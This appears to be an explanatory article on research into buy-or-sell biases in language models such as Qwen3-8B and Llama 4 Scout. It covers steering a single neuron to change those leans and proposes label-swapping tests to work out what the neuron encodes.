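Mistral Small looked neutral under the original prompt. It then presumably received the message that tests had found no clear lean and that it should weigh the evidence evenly, after which it answered "buy" every time. A lean that can go from nothing to the maximum because of a reassuring paragraph is hard to call a stable disposition. Qwen3-8B's lean towards buying persisted through all three changes, though its size varied.

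The size of the adjustment also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B needed a $\Delta$ of −11.44 to become neutral in the balanced scenarios but −34.42 in the search experiment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a new task may require a new calibration or even a different neuron.

### What the neuron could carry

The experiment supports the claim that the bias score tracks something inside the model that researchers can change. The researchers selected the neuron's settings using one group of companies, and those settings also worked on the other group. The prompt and arguments stayed the same, so they can't explain the change in the score.

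However, the researchers chose the neuron because it shifted the model between "buy" and "sell". It could represent a view of companies, but it could equally represent general optimism about shares, a tendency to accept whatever is proposed, or a preference for the word "buy", all of which would also move the bias score.

The search experiment is evidence against a mere preference for a word, because a search query is not a choice between "buy" and "sell". But the adjustment in that experiment was three times as large, so it may have had additional effects. Views about particular companies are also an unlikely explanation, because the selection method favours neurons that shift decisions the same way for every company, and in the two models with strong leans nearly all the changed decisions went from "buy" to "sell".

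Removing the company's name also tests whether a model's lean depends on recognising the company. Qwen3-8B kept about 70% of its original score, so most of its lean probably did not. Llama 4 Scout's lean disappeared, as it would if it came from knowledge of the companies. But the new prompt also told the models to rely only on the financial evidence, and that instruction may have caused the change. Some arguments may still have identified the company, since a reference to the 737 MAX points to Boeing.

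Qwen3-8B may prefer some companies to others in addition to its general lean. In a simulated portfolio, it rated 427 shares each week using only news about the market and each company's sector. Many shares had the highest possible score until shifting the neuron spread the scores out. This could happen if the model's preferences differed across these companies or sectors but its general lean had pushed all their scores to the maximum. Each weekly score came from only four decisions, so small changes in the prompt may also have caused some of the spread.

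Changing the answer labels would be a more direct test. The prompt could use "K" for buying and "M" for selling in half of the trials, and the reverse in the other half. Another version could ask whether the investor should avoid the shares, so that "yes" becomes the unfavourable answer. Suppose that a particular adjustment normally reduces the number of "buy" answers. If the experimenter keeps the same neuron and the same adjustment, the possible explanations predict different results:

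| What the neuron carries | Codes instead of "buy" and "sell" | "Should the investor avoid these shares?" |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for the word "buy" | No effect | No effect |
| A tendency to accept proposals | Little or no effect | Fewer "yes" answers |
| General optimism about shares | Fewer decisions to buy | More "yes" answers |
| Views of particular companies | The effect depends on the company | The effect depends on the company |

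Park and colleagues do not report a test with relabelled answers. They also do not report applying the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons, which would show how unusual the selected neuron is. That comparison matters because two established methods that alter thousands of values at once also moved the bias score steadily in all five models.

Even a successful relabelling test would not show that the model stores its preference in that neuron, because the place where researchers can change a choice may differ from the place where the preference is easiest to detect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read their Qwen model's preference for early or late rewards most accurately from layer 26 but change it most effectively at layers 19 to 22.
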